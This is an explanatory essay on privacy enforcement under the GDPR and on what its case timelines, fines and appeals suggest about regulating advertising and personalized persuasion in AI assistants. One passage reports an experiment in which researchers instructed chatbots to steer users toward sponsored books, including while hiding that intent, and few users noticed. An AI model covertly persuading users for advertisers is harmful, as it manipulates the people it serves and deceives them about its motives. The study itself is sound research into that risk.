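# What privacy enforcement history predicts about regulating personalized persuasion by AI assistants

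## Behavioral advertising, AI assistants and the laws that apply to them

In behavioral advertising, a company chooses ads for a particular person using records of that person's past behavior, such as pages visited, searches and purchases. Contextual advertising, the older kind, needs no such records because it matches ads to the content around them. A magazine about sleep, for example, carries a mattress ad regardless of who is reading. Behavioral advertising funds much of the free internet, and regulators in Europe and the United States have spent years trying to restrain it, mainly through privacy law.

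AI assistants are conversational AI products for the general public, such as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Copilot. People tell them about their debts, marriages and health, and several of the companies that run them now show advertising inside the product or use chats to choose advertising elsewhere. Critics fear that this will lead to personalized persuasion, meaning attempts to change what someone believes, buys or does that draw on what the persuader knows about that person. Rules against some forms of it exist, but many are new. Privacy cases against behavioral advertising go back much further and are the closest available evidence of how the newer rules will work in practice.

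### How behavioral advertising works

Behavioral advertising starts with observing users through advertising companies' code in websites and apps, such as cookies (small files that a site stores in the browser) and pixels (invisible images that report each page view). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, spent four years studying nine social media and video platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, the FTC found that the platforms widely collected and shared personal information for their advertising businesses.

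An advertising company then builds a profile by linking the observations to an identifier, such as an account or a phone's advertising ID, and inferring from them, for example, that someone has a new baby or is about to move house.

When somebody opens a page with an empty advertising slot, the page sends information about the visitor and the content on the screen to a company that auctions the slot, as EFF explains. Supply-side platforms work mostly for publishers with space to sell, demand-side platforms help advertisers decide what a given viewer is worth to them, and exchanges connect the two (Geoghegan, 2025, *What is Real Time Bidding?*). The process takes milliseconds and happens 178 trillion times a year across the United States and Europe. Bidders can receive the visitor's data even when they lose. The FTC (2024) acted against the data broker Mobilewalla over data obtained this way,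 and its remedies include a ban on keeping auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auctions. Facebook and Google also run their own auctions, in which the advertiser describes the audience it wants and the platform keeps the profiles and chooses who sees the ad.

After the winner's ad appears, a pixel in the advertiser's online shop reports whether the person who saw it went on to buy. The advertiser uses this information to adjust its bids. The purchase is also added to the person's profile, so measuring the results of one ad provides data for targeting the next. A rule against tracking therefore makes it harder for advertisers to count the sales that follow their ads, as well as to target them.

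### Three ways an assistant can serve persuasion

Suppose that a user writes to an assistant late one night that she has slept badly for a month, and asks what to do about her insomnia. Some weeks earlier she told it that she had started working night shifts. A mattress company would like to reach her. The assistant's operator could help in any of these ways:

| Way | Data | Decision | What she sees |
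|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled ad beside the answer | The current chat and, with personalization on, earlier chats and memory | Which ad goes under this answer | A mattress ad with a "sponsored" label |
| Chats used to target ads elsewhere | Interests that the company infers from the chat and joins to her social media account | Which ads she gets in other apps, perhaps days later | A mattress ad in her Instagram feed |
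| Influence inside the answer | Whatever she has told the assistant | Which products the answer names and how it describes them | Advice that happens to recommend the mattress |

ChatGPT is the best-known AI assistant that shows labeled ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. According to its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, relevance and advertisers' bids both affect the ranking. The trade publication PPC Land reasonably calls this an auction. Advertisers see total views and clicks but never the chats.

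The personalization setting determines whether ChatGPT's ads are contextual or behavioral. When it is off, ads are contextual because they depend on the current chat and a few basics such as general location. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that users are asked to opt in before personalized ads begin. OpenAI has also built familiar measurement and targeting tools for advertisers, including pixel tracking, custom audiences and conversion optimization, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries*.

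The user should see no ad when she asks about insomnia, because OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about personal health. But if she then asks which mattress to buy, that is a shopping question, and Help Net Security uses the same one to illustrate how the ads work. OpenAI's exclusion limits where ads may appear, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant's memory of her sleepless month may help select an ad in a later chat about mattresses.

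Meta takes the second route. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, in most regions, it would use people's interactions with its AI features to help choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. For example, it said someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that the revised privacy policy covers prompts, responses, the actions people request and the feedback they give. Meta excludes conversations about health, religion, politics and several other subjects from ad selection. The insomnia should therefore not affect which ads appear, though the night shifts and an interest in mattresses presumably could. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organizations asked the FTC to investigate and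 suspend the practice. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) had already warned that chat logs, including questions about health, would be valuable to advertisers.

An assistant can also promote products in the answer itself, without a separate ad slot. Mooij and Puri (2025), in *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations*, imagine a person who asks an assistant for help after a break-up and gets advice to spend money on self-care, with convenient links to clothes and shoes. An assistant might tell the sleepless user that many night-shift workers do better on a firmer mattress, and then name a brand. OpenAI rules this out for ChatGPT and says its ads run on separate systems from the chat model.

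*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers picked a book from a real Kindle catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so participants choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. In an ordinary search interface that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly higher. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered it only to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and fewer than 15% of participants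 in that group reported any bias.

The participants got their books free, so the 61% is not good evidence about larger purchases, such as a mattress that costs hundreds of dollars. The models also steered people because the researchers told them to, so the experiment doesn't show whether any commercial assistant does so. And it compared active promotion with passive placement, so it did not test whether promotion works better with a personal profile than without one. Evidence on that question is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages that matched people's personality or values beat generic ones, but also large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. The literature review in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) also includes a finding of only modest gains from personalization. If most of the persuasive effect comes from the conversation itself, a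 law that restricts the profile will leave much of that effect in place.

### What each law regulates

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since 25 May 2018 and regulates personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, including chats in a logged-in account. A company must collect such data for stated purposes, may not reuse them for incompatible ones, and needs a legal basis for each use. National regulators enforce the GDPR. Cross-border cases are run by the lead authority, which is the regulator in the country where the company has its EU headquarters. Under the older ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs consent before it stores a cookie on someone's phone or computer, or reads information from it, unless this is necessary to provide a service the person asked for.

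Consumer law regulates how traders treat buyers, regardless of what data they hold. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. Courts usually apply it with an average consumer in mind, someone reasonably informed and circumspect, and give more protection to groups such as children. Mooij and Puri ask whether this standard requires people who use an assistant to suspect a sales motive even when they look up an apple pie recipe.

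The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) put their heaviest duties on the largest platforms. Under the DSA, the European Commission can designate services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must then assess and reduce the risks they create. It designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI will have to publish a repository of its ads, but that nobody yet knows how far the designation extends beyond search to ordinary chat. The DMA sets fixed duties for "gatekeepers", including a limit on combining a person's data across services without consent. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) describes a German competition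 case against Facebook as a direct inspiration for that law. The DMA does not list generative AI, but it covers search engines, so the Commission might be able to apply it to ChatGPT.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems based on what they do and how much risk they pose. Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative techniques and certain ways of exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and it sets its own legal tests for them.

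The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the FTC often uses it to hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is such a promise, and if it proved false, the FTC would have clear grounds for a deception case. States also have their own privacy statutes, of which California's is the best known, and consumer protection laws that their attorneys general enforce.

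### Consent, contract and legitimate interests

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. Disputes over advertising have mostly concerned three of them: consent, contract and legitimate interests. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted all three in July 2023, in the case between Meta and Germany's competition authority.

Consent is a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement. People may withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Consent may not be freely given if a company requires people to accept data uses that its service does not need. According to the law firm William Fry's summary of the judgment, users must be able to refuse such uses, including personalized advertising, without giving up the service.

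The contract basis covers data uses that are necessary to perform an agreement with the user. The CJEU held that a use is necessary only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the service. It is not enough that the use is mentioned in the terms or is helpful. The court doubted that even personalized content is necessary for a social network, since the company could offer an equivalent service without it. If a service has separable parts, the company must justify the data use for each part separately.

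A company can rely on legitimate interests to use personal data without consent if it meets three conditions. It must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must have no less intrusive means that would work just as well, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh its own. William Fry thinks it unlikely that personalized advertising will meet these conditions. Marketing in general has better prospects. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the national regulators, recognize that direct marketing can be a legitimate interest. A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes that people's reasonable expectations affect whether such marketing is lawful.

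Contract comfortably covers reading the sleepless user's question to answer it. It probably does not cover searching her earlier chats for a reason to show her a mattress ad, so the company would most likely need her consent for that. Her question also reveals something about her health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using health data unless a further exception applies, such as explicit consent, and contract is not one of the exceptions.

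The CJEU held in 2023 that the Article 9 prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as a block and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole block under the prohibition. A long chat history looks very much like such a block. A company that sorts topics as they arrive would presumably argue that it does separate the data. The 2023 case concerned browsing data, and the court did not have to decide whether such sorting is enough.

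### The forecasting problem

Suppose this user complains to a regulator that an assistant used her insomnia to sell her a mattress. A forecaster might try to predict how long it will take before anyone orders the company to stop, and whether the company will obey or bring the practice back in another form. Forecasters start with a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to inform the new one, and a base rate, which is the share of those cases in which a given outcome occurred. To take invented figures, if regulators needed more than three years in 14 of 20 comparable cases, the starting estimate of the chance that a new case will take that long would be 70%. With so few cases, chance alone makes that estimate uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The forecaster then has the harder task of adjusting the estimate for whatever makes the new case different.

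Some features of past enforcement come from institutions and should recur with AI assistants. A GDPR complaint about an assistant follows the same procedure, through a lead authority, as a complaint about a social network. The company can appeal, try a different legal basis or redesign its consent screen. These procedures cause much of the enforcement lag, which is the time from a complaint, or from the start of a practice, to a decision that changes the practice.

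Other features depend on facts that assistants change. Trackers collect most of their data without the user's active help, but people volunteer information to an assistant in conversation. An assistant can also write a new persuasive message for each user, while a conventional ad shows many people the same thing. A few providers dominate the market for assistants, unlike real-time bidding, which spreads data among thousands of companies. Meta reports more than a billion monthly users of Meta AI, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports over 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT. Any of these differences might speed up or slow down enforcement, so a forecast has to specify the direction and size of each effect.

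## How long a privacy case takes, from complaint to decision

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed four complaints on behalf of individual users. It accused Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Google's Android of "forced consent", because people had to accept the company's data use or give up the service. According to PPC Land (2025), noyb sent the Facebook complaint to Austria's regulator, the Instagram one to Belgium's, the WhatsApp one to Hamburg's and the Google one to France's. The three Meta complaints ended up in Ireland, where Meta has its EU headquarters.

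The Facebook case is the best documented of the three. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2022), attached a chronology to its decision, so readers can work out how long each stage took.

### The Facebook case, step by step

People can complain to the regulator in their own country, which passes a cross-border case to the lead authority. In one 2018 case, Austria's regulator passed on the complaint in five days, on 30 May, and Ireland's regulator, the lead authority, opened its inquiry on 20 August.

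**Inquiry.** An Irish investigator gathered both sides' arguments and wrote a report for a separate decision-maker. The draft report took until June 2019 and the final one until April 2020. By December 2018 noyb was already accusing the regulator of delay and bias, which the investigator denied. Much of the correspondence was about procedure: what the complaint covered, whether noyb could see material that Facebook called confidential, and whether Irish or Austrian procedural law applied. Helen Dixon, then Ireland's only data protection commissioner, wrote that "the essential facts relevant to this Complaint are simple and not in dispute".

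**Draft decision.** Dixon received the final report on 4 April 2020 and sent the parties a preliminary draft 13 months later, on 14 May 2021. After another round of submissions, Ireland sent its draft decision to the other regulators in October 2021. In it, Dixon accepted that a contract with users could justify behavioral advertising, faulted Facebook only for explaining itself badly, and proposed fines totaling €28 million to €36 million. This was the other regulators' first formal chance to object, 40 months into a case that took 55.

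**Objections.** Other regulators have four weeks to object to a draft. The lead authority must then either revise it or refer the dispute to the EDPB, but the GDPR set no deadline for choosing. Once it has the file, the EDPB has a month to rule, a second month if the matter is complex, and two more weeks if it cannot reach a two-thirds majority. These fixed periods add up to about three and a half months. In the Facebook case, the EDPB ruled 14 months after Ireland's draft, and most of the extra time presumably passed before the referral, when no deadline applied.

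On 5 December 2022 the EDPB reversed Ireland on the main point, holding in *Binding Decision 3/2022* (2022) that Facebook could not rely on contract as a legal basis for behavioral advertising. The EDPB (2022) announced parallel rulings on Instagram and WhatsApp. It also told Ireland to investigate whether the three services used sensitive data, such as health information, for advertising and other purposes.

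**Final decision.** The lead authority then has one month to adopt a decision that follows the EDPB's ruling. Ireland issued the Facebook and Instagram decisions on 31 December 2022 and the WhatsApp decision in January 2023. The final Facebook fine was €210 million.

Meta then switched to a different legal basis and continued behavioral advertising without consent. In July 2023 Norway's regulator used the GDPR's urgency procedure, which lets a national authority act on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. On 27 October 2023 the EDPB ordered Ireland to ban the practice across the European Economic Area. That was 65 months after the original complaint but less than four months after Norway acted. The urgency procedure had a head start because the EDPB and the CJEU had already settled most of the law.

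The instruction about sensitive data led to no investigation for two years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission refused to open the new investigations and sued the EDPB, arguing that the board had no power to order them. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 29 January 2025. The Commission's *Annual Report 2025* records the court's ruling that regulators may object to the scope of an investigation as well as to its findings, and that the EDPB may then order the lead authority to investigate further. Schrems, who chairs noyb, said the case now "starts again from square one". noyb had won on the contract question, but the part about sensitive data was no further advanced than in 2018, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft said of the whole complaint. That part is the most relevant to an AI assistant with a month of chats about insomnia in its memory.

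A company can add to the delay before the regulator reaches a decision. In 2018 another user asked Meta for a copy of data that its automated download tools did not provide. Meta refused, and the user later complained. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says it issued a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in court that December.

### The lags compared

Of three other complaints from 2018, one was decided faster than Meta's 55 months and two took longer. On 28 May the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net filed collective complaints with France's regulator against several technology companies. The one against Amazon went to Luxembourg, which decided it in July 2021. The one against LinkedIn went to Ireland, which decided it on 22 October 2024. In September 2018 Johnny Ryan, then at the browser company Brave, complained to the Irish regulator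 about real-time bidding, the automated auctions for online ads. Ireland opened an inquiry into Google's part in the auctions in May 2019 and had not issued a decision by the end of 2025. Belgium ruled on related complaints in February 2022, but against IAB Europe, the trade body behind the industry's consent standard.

| Case and lead authority | Complaint | First decision | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
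| Amazon, Luxembourg | 28 May 2018 | July 2021 | 38 |
| Meta, legal basis for ads, Ireland | 25 May 2018 | 31 December 2022 | 55 |
| LinkedIn, Ireland | 28 May 2018 | 22 October 2024 | 77 |
| Google, real-time bidding, Ireland | 12 September 2018 | None by end of 2025 | Over 87 |
| Meta, sensitive data, Ireland | 25 May 2018 | None by end of 2025 | Over 91 |

Meta's three services share a row because Ireland decided their cases within two weeks of each other and on much the same question. The three finished cases took a median of 55 months.

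That figure is too low because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing from it. At the start of 2023, the same calculation would have included only Amazon and Meta, for a median of 46 months. LinkedIn then raised it to 55. Including the two open cases raises the median to 77 months, almost six and a half years, however long those two eventually take, because both have already passed 77 months. The sample is only five cases, all of them contested complaints against some of the largest companies in the world. It can help estimate how long a fight over an assistant's advertising might last, but it is a poor guide to small requests, such as asking a gym to delete an old account.

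Many cases in a much larger set are also unfinished. According to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), regulators had not decided 85.9% of the group's 800 or more cases, and more than 58% had been waiting over 18 months. Regulators had reached a legal determination in only 3.9%.

### What the 1.3% figure counts

In *Data Protection Day* (2025), noyb used EDPB figures for 2018 to 2023 to calculate that, on average, 1.3% of GDPR cases before national regulators ended in a fine. Slovakia had the highest share, at 6.84%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.19%. The share was 0.26% in Ireland, 0.10% in France and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

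The denominator includes both complaints and investigations that regulators opened themselves. Most complaints are very different from the Facebook case. In Ireland in 2025, 42% were solely about access to personal data and 17% were about deletion. The Data Protection Commission says most access complaints stem from another problem, such as a falling-out with an employer, a dispute about money or bad customer service. Some complaints turn out to be unfounded, some end when the company hands over the data, and some are still open. All of these lower the percentage, but they aren't evidence that a regulator left a serious violation unpunished.

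The share of Irish privacy cases that led to a fine in 2025 depends heavily on which cases are counted. The regulator imposed fines in four cases that year, which is 0.02% of the 16,160 new cases it logged, 0.12% of the 3,385 that went on to complaint handling, 40% of its ten final decisions and 100% of the four large inquiries it concluded. None of these percentages is the probability that a serious violation is punished, because the first two include too many trivial cases and the last two exclude unreported violations and the 87 inquiries still open at the end of the year. Estimating that probability properly would require a count of serious violations made independently of the regulators' case files, which the EDPB statistics do not include.

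Comparing countries is harder still because regulators have counted cases differently, though the EDPB has started a project to align their statistics. The share of cases in which a country issues a fine is also a poor guide to how much it fines. Slovakia has the highest share, but Ireland fines the most, averaging about €476 million a year. France is near the bottom by share, yet it fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after noyb's complaint.

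The group compares privacy fines with speeding tickets in Spain, where the privacy regulator issued 378 fines in 2022 after receiving 15,128 complaints, while drivers received 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison reasonably suggests that regulators could handle routine violations, such as unanswered access requests and unlawful cookie banners, in bulk, much as traffic authorities handle speeding. But it doesn't show how likely speeding is to be punished, because nobody knows what share of speeding drivers got a ticket.

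### Ireland's workload and its settlements

Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports that new cases rose by 45% in 2025 and that many complainants now use AI to write to it, which adds to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. It had a budget of €29.12 million and ended the year with 295 staff. Since 2018 it has been the lead authority for 1,927 valid cross-border complaints and has concluded 1,519 of them, or 79%. In 2025, however, it received 315 such complaints and concluded 208, so the backlog grew by 107.

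Of those 208 complaints, 163 ended in what the regulator calls an amicable resolution. The regulator rejected or dismissed another 34 and issued formal decisions in six. In an amicable resolution, the regulator contacts the company, the company does something to satisfy the complainant, and the case closes without a ruling on whether anyone broke the law. The Irish regulator argues that this can often be the best outcome for the complainant, particularly when the risk is low or the dispute began as a misunderstanding.

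Critics of amicable resolution see it as a way to avoid decisions. noyb complains that many authorities close cases or negotiate with companies that have broken the law. The campaign group Ekō (2026) describes a Norwegian who complained about Meta in 2024. In April 2026 the Irish regulator asked the complainant to consider dropping the complaint so that it could record an amicable resolution, and the complainant refused in May.

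Both sides are partly right, because the complaints differ. Someone who asks for a copy of their data and gets it has received what the law promises. But a complaint about the legal basis for advertising concerns everyone who uses the service. If the company settles by switching off personalized ads for one person, it can keep showing them to everyone else, and those users have no ruling to rely on. The 79% completion rate is therefore weak evidence that Ireland could deal quickly with a complaint about ads in an AI assistant.

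### Why the large cases are slow

Regulators usually blame long cases on a lack of money and staff. The Irish regulator's 2025 budget was smaller than the nearly €37 million the Dutch regulator had in 2023, although the Irish regulator is responsible for far more of the largest technology companies. However, noyb points out that the Dutch budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. That is a fair warning that more money doesn't automatically produce more enforcement, but it doesn't show that Irish cases would take just as long if more people were writing decisions.

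The GDPR's legal design may also cause delay, and the Google complaint offers a rough test. France decided it in under eight months, while the Facebook complaint, which the same group filed on the same day with a similar argument, took 55. France could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet control the data use in question, so the company had no lead authority for it. The difference suggests that cooperation among regulators causes delay, but cooperation can't explain most of the delay in the LinkedIn case, where about 74 of the 77 months had passed in Ireland before it sent its draft to the other regulators in July 2024. They raised no objections.

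A purely domestic case also took years, even though no foreign regulator could object and no technology company was involved. In October 2019 Ireland opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a laboratory system at a public hospital in Tullamore. As in the Facebook case, a long wait followed the end of the investigation. The investigators finished their reports in March 2021, and the Data Protection Commission issued a draft decision almost five years later, in December 2025.

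The concentration of companies in Ireland makes such a queue longer. Nearly every large case goes to one office, so the system depends heavily on how fast that office works. A single commissioner made the decisions there for most of this period, and Ireland moved to a three-person commission only in October 2025. But concentration can't fully explain the delays. Luxembourg, which supervises far fewer large companies, still took more than three years to decide its Amazon case, and noyb's undecided cases are spread across Europe.

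The remaining explanation is the regulators' preferences. Critics regard Ireland as reluctant to confront companies that matter to its economy. They can point to the Meta case, in which Ireland accepted the contract argument, lost at the EDPB, and then went to court to avoid a further investigation. Ireland says it was defending a legal limit on the EDPB's powers, on which no court had yet ruled. Reluctance could explain the content of the Facebook draft and the two years lost over sensitive data. It explains nothing about the hospital case and much less about the LinkedIn case, in which Ireland itself rejected the company's use of consent, contract and legitimate interests.

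The evidence suggests that the main delay occurs inside the lead authority, between the end of an investigation and a finished draft decision. The most likely causes are repeated rounds of submissions and too few decision-makers. Disagreement among regulators added 14 months to the Meta case but hardly any time to the LinkedIn case.

### The new deadlines

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518, *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, which sets deadlines for most of these steps. The regulator that receives a cross-border complaint has six weeks to pass it on, and the presumed lead authority has six weeks to confirm that the case belongs to it. Within three months of that confirmation, the lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the key issues, including the planned scope of the investigation. If the authorities try and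 fail to agree on the scope of a complaint case, the EDPB decides.

The lead authority must submit its draft decision within 15 months of confirming that it is in charge. It may extend this once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. Simple cases have a limit of 12 months, with up to two more where national law requires extra proceedings. Cases that affect large numbers of people in several countries do not, in principle, qualify as simple, so the 15-month limit would almost certainly apply to a complaint about advertising in a popular assistant. After objections, the lead authority has three months to revise its draft or refer the dispute to the EDPB. This step previously had no deadline, which probably delayed the Facebook case by most of a year.

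If everyone met these deadlines, a disputed case would take about 27 months: 3 for the transfer, 15 for the draft, 4 for objections and referral, 4 for the EDPB and 1 for the final decision. A full extension would bring the total to 39 months. A second revised draft, or a pause while the EDPB settles the scope, would add to either figure. Facebook's case took 55 months, including more than 37 from the opening of the inquiry to the draft, so the new rules would have shortened it considerably if Ireland had followed them. The dispute about sensitive data could also have reached the EDPB in early 2019 instead of 2022, if another regulator had raised it by then.

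In exchange, regulators lose most of their freedom to object to an investigation's scope at the end. The IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC* reports that the EDPB had supported early agreement on scope but wanted to keep the right to object later. Under the new rules, that right survives only in limited circumstances, for example when new facts reveal a significant risk to people's rights. Regulators who overlook an issue in the first few months may not be able to raise it later in that case.

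The deadlines are weak because a late decision remains valid and the regulator faces no direct penalty, though there are two indirect sanctions. A court must consider missed deadlines when a complainant sues a regulator for failing to handle a case. And if the lead authority misses an extended deadline, a regulator that had warned of a need to act can impose temporary measures in its own country without having to prove urgency. This would make Norway's route against Meta easier to repeat, and it may matter more than the deadlines themselves.

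The regulation leaves several causes of delay in place. It adds no staff, and it doesn't cover appeals, apart from a preference stated in its introductory recitals that companies wait for a final decision before suing. The 15-month deadline runs from when a lead authority confirms its responsibility for a complaint, so it does not obviously apply to inquiries that regulators open on their own initiative, such as Ireland's inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts on X to train the Grok models. That inquiry began in April 2025 and was still at the information-gathering stage at the end of the year. The new early-resolution procedure is for complaints about individual rights such as access and deletion, so it appears not to cover disputes about the legal basis for advertising.

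The rules apply from 2 April 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes, and the new timetable covers only complaints lodged after they take effect. If the sleepless user from the mattress example complains before then, her whole case will follow the old procedure. If she complains shortly afterwards and the regulators meet every deadline, she can expect a decision around mid-2029, or mid-2030 with a full extension.

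## What happens after a decision: appeals, unpaid fines and compliance orders

A regulator's decision against a large company usually combines a fine for past conduct with a compliance order, which requires the company to change a practice. The company usually appeals, and in Ireland it pays nothing while the appeal is pending. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a public register last updated on 20 April 2026, lists €4.04 billion in fines. The regulator had collected about €20 million of that, or 0.5%, including €17 million from a single fine against Meta in March 2022. The other 20 collected fines, mostly from public bodies and banks, totaled about €3 million.

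### Why the Irish fines go unpaid

Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it. If the company doesn't appeal, the regulator asks the Circuit Court for confirmation and then gives the company 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, the regulator cannot collect until the appeal is over, and the company doesn't first have to convince a judge that it has a good case. If the company earns 8% a year on its money, each year of delay on a €390 million fine is worth about €31 million, minus legal costs and any interest a court might add. Of the 12 fines above €1 million on the register, 11 are under appeal.

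Both of Ireland's large advertising fines are among them: Meta's €390 million for Facebook and Instagram, from December 2022, and LinkedIn's €310 million, from October 2024. LinkedIn's appeal is still at an early stage. Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision* describes an April 2026 High Court ruling on what kind of appeal the law allows. The court held that LinkedIn must challenge the fine under one provision and the findings against it under another, and that the court may replace the regulator's decision on the fine with its own. The Supreme Court will hear an appeal on these preliminary issues, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026).

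Other appeals are waiting for the EU's courts. Echo Live's *Meta challenge over €265m fines* reports that the High Court adjourned Meta's appeal against a €265 million fine until an EU court rules in a related case. In February 2026 the CJEU held that companies can challenge the EDPB's binding decisions directly (Healy and Hunt, 2026, *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*). The EDPB used such decisions to settle the Meta advertising cases, so a company in a similar dispute may now be able to challenge the same ruling in two court systems.

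Total fines imposed have grown since April, but the amount paid has not. In September, *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) put the fines imposed at about €4.5 billion and the amount paid at barely €20 million, so Meta and LinkedIn had still not paid. In November, Google challenged a new €403 million fine over location data.

Ireland's unpaid fines make up much of the European total. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counted €7.1 billion in fines across Europe by January 2026. About two-thirds of that is unpaid Irish fines and one Luxembourg fine against Amazon that a court has since annulled.

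### The Amazon case

Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, decided the Amazon case on 15 July 2021, 38 months after the complaint. It found that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interests for its behavioral advertising, fined it €746 million and gave it six months to comply. Each day of delay after that would add €746,000, so 1,000 days would double the total.

Amazon appealed in October 2021 and asked for the order to be suspended in the meantime. According to a ruling by the Tribunal administratif (2021), Luxembourg's lower administrative court, Amazon argued that a switch to consent would take tens of thousands of hours of engineering, could not be reversed, and would force it to drop partners who could not collect consent themselves. The engineering cannot have been the main cost, since even 50,000 hours at €200 an hour would come to only €10 million. Amazon also argued that it would lose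 targeting data on everyone who did not consent, which would presumably have cost more. The court's president suspended the order that December.

In March 2025 the same court upheld the whole decision, but the CNPD (2025) noted that the decision's effects remained suspended during any further appeal. Amazon appealed, and on 12 March 2026 the higher Administrative Court annulled the decision. The appeals took 56 months, a year and a half longer than the original case.

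The higher court nevertheless agreed with the regulator on most of the substance. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746m GDPR fine* (2026), the court confirmed that Amazon had lacked a valid legal basis and had broken the rules on transparency, access, correction and deletion. It excluded only a finding about the right to object, because the CNPD had not given Amazon a chance to answer that charge. The court set the fine aside because the CNPD had never examined whether Amazon was at fault and had imposed it almost automatically, without considering whether another measure would be enough.

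The GDPR requires regulators to consider whether a violation was intentional or negligent. The CNPD had treated this as one factor in setting the amount of Amazon's fine. In two judgments of 5 December 2023, *Deutsche Wohnen* and *Nacionalinis*, the CJEU held that a regulator may fine a company only if it was at fault. Negligence is enough, and a company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it actually knew. The judgments came more than two years after the CNPD's decision, but a CJEU interpretation applies from the day the law took effect. The Luxembourg court declined to assess fault itself because Amazon was entitled to have the regulator do so first. The CNPD must now decide whether Amazon was negligent by the standards of the time and, if so, whether a fine is still appropriate.

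Regulators now know about the fault requirement, so it should cause fewer annulments. Negligence is also easier to show once the law is clear. After the CJEU's 2023 judgment against Meta, a company could hardly be unaware that contract is a doubtful legal basis for behavioral advertising. Companies that try something new have a better defense. For example, the judgment did not settle whether an assistant can avoid the ban on using health data by sorting chats by topic, so an operator that does this could plausibly say it acted in good faith. The first fines for new practices by AI assistants may therefore be the easiest to overturn.

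By the time of a hearing in January 2026, Amazon had switched to relying on consent, and the CNPD had accepted the new arrangement. Paperjam's *CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* (2026) reports that this made the order and the daily penalty moot. The CNPD (2026) credits its action with bringing Amazon into compliance. That is plausible, but the order had been suspended since December 2021, and the CJEU's 2023 judgment had made it much harder for any advertiser to defend legitimate interests as a legal basis. Amazon may have been responding to the CNPD's action, the CJEU's judgment, or both.

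### Courts can suspend orders too

Neither Ireland nor Luxembourg automatically suspends a compliance order when a company appeals. The company has to persuade a judge to suspend it, which makes an order harder to postpone than an Irish fine. In April 2025 Ireland fined TikTok €530 million for giving staff in China access to Europeans' data, and ordered it to suspend the transfers unless it brought them into line with the GDPR. The High Court paused the order that November. Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok* reports that the judge found the evidence of TikTok's losses robust and the harm to users far from certain.

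Ireland's Supreme Court upheld the suspension in April 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok*. The court also confirmed that a company must show a strong case to get a suspension, as the law firm Matheson notes in *Raising the Bar*. An AI company seeking a suspension could make the same comparison of harms. It can document its lost advertising revenue in detail, while the harm from one well-targeted mattress ad is small and hard to prove.

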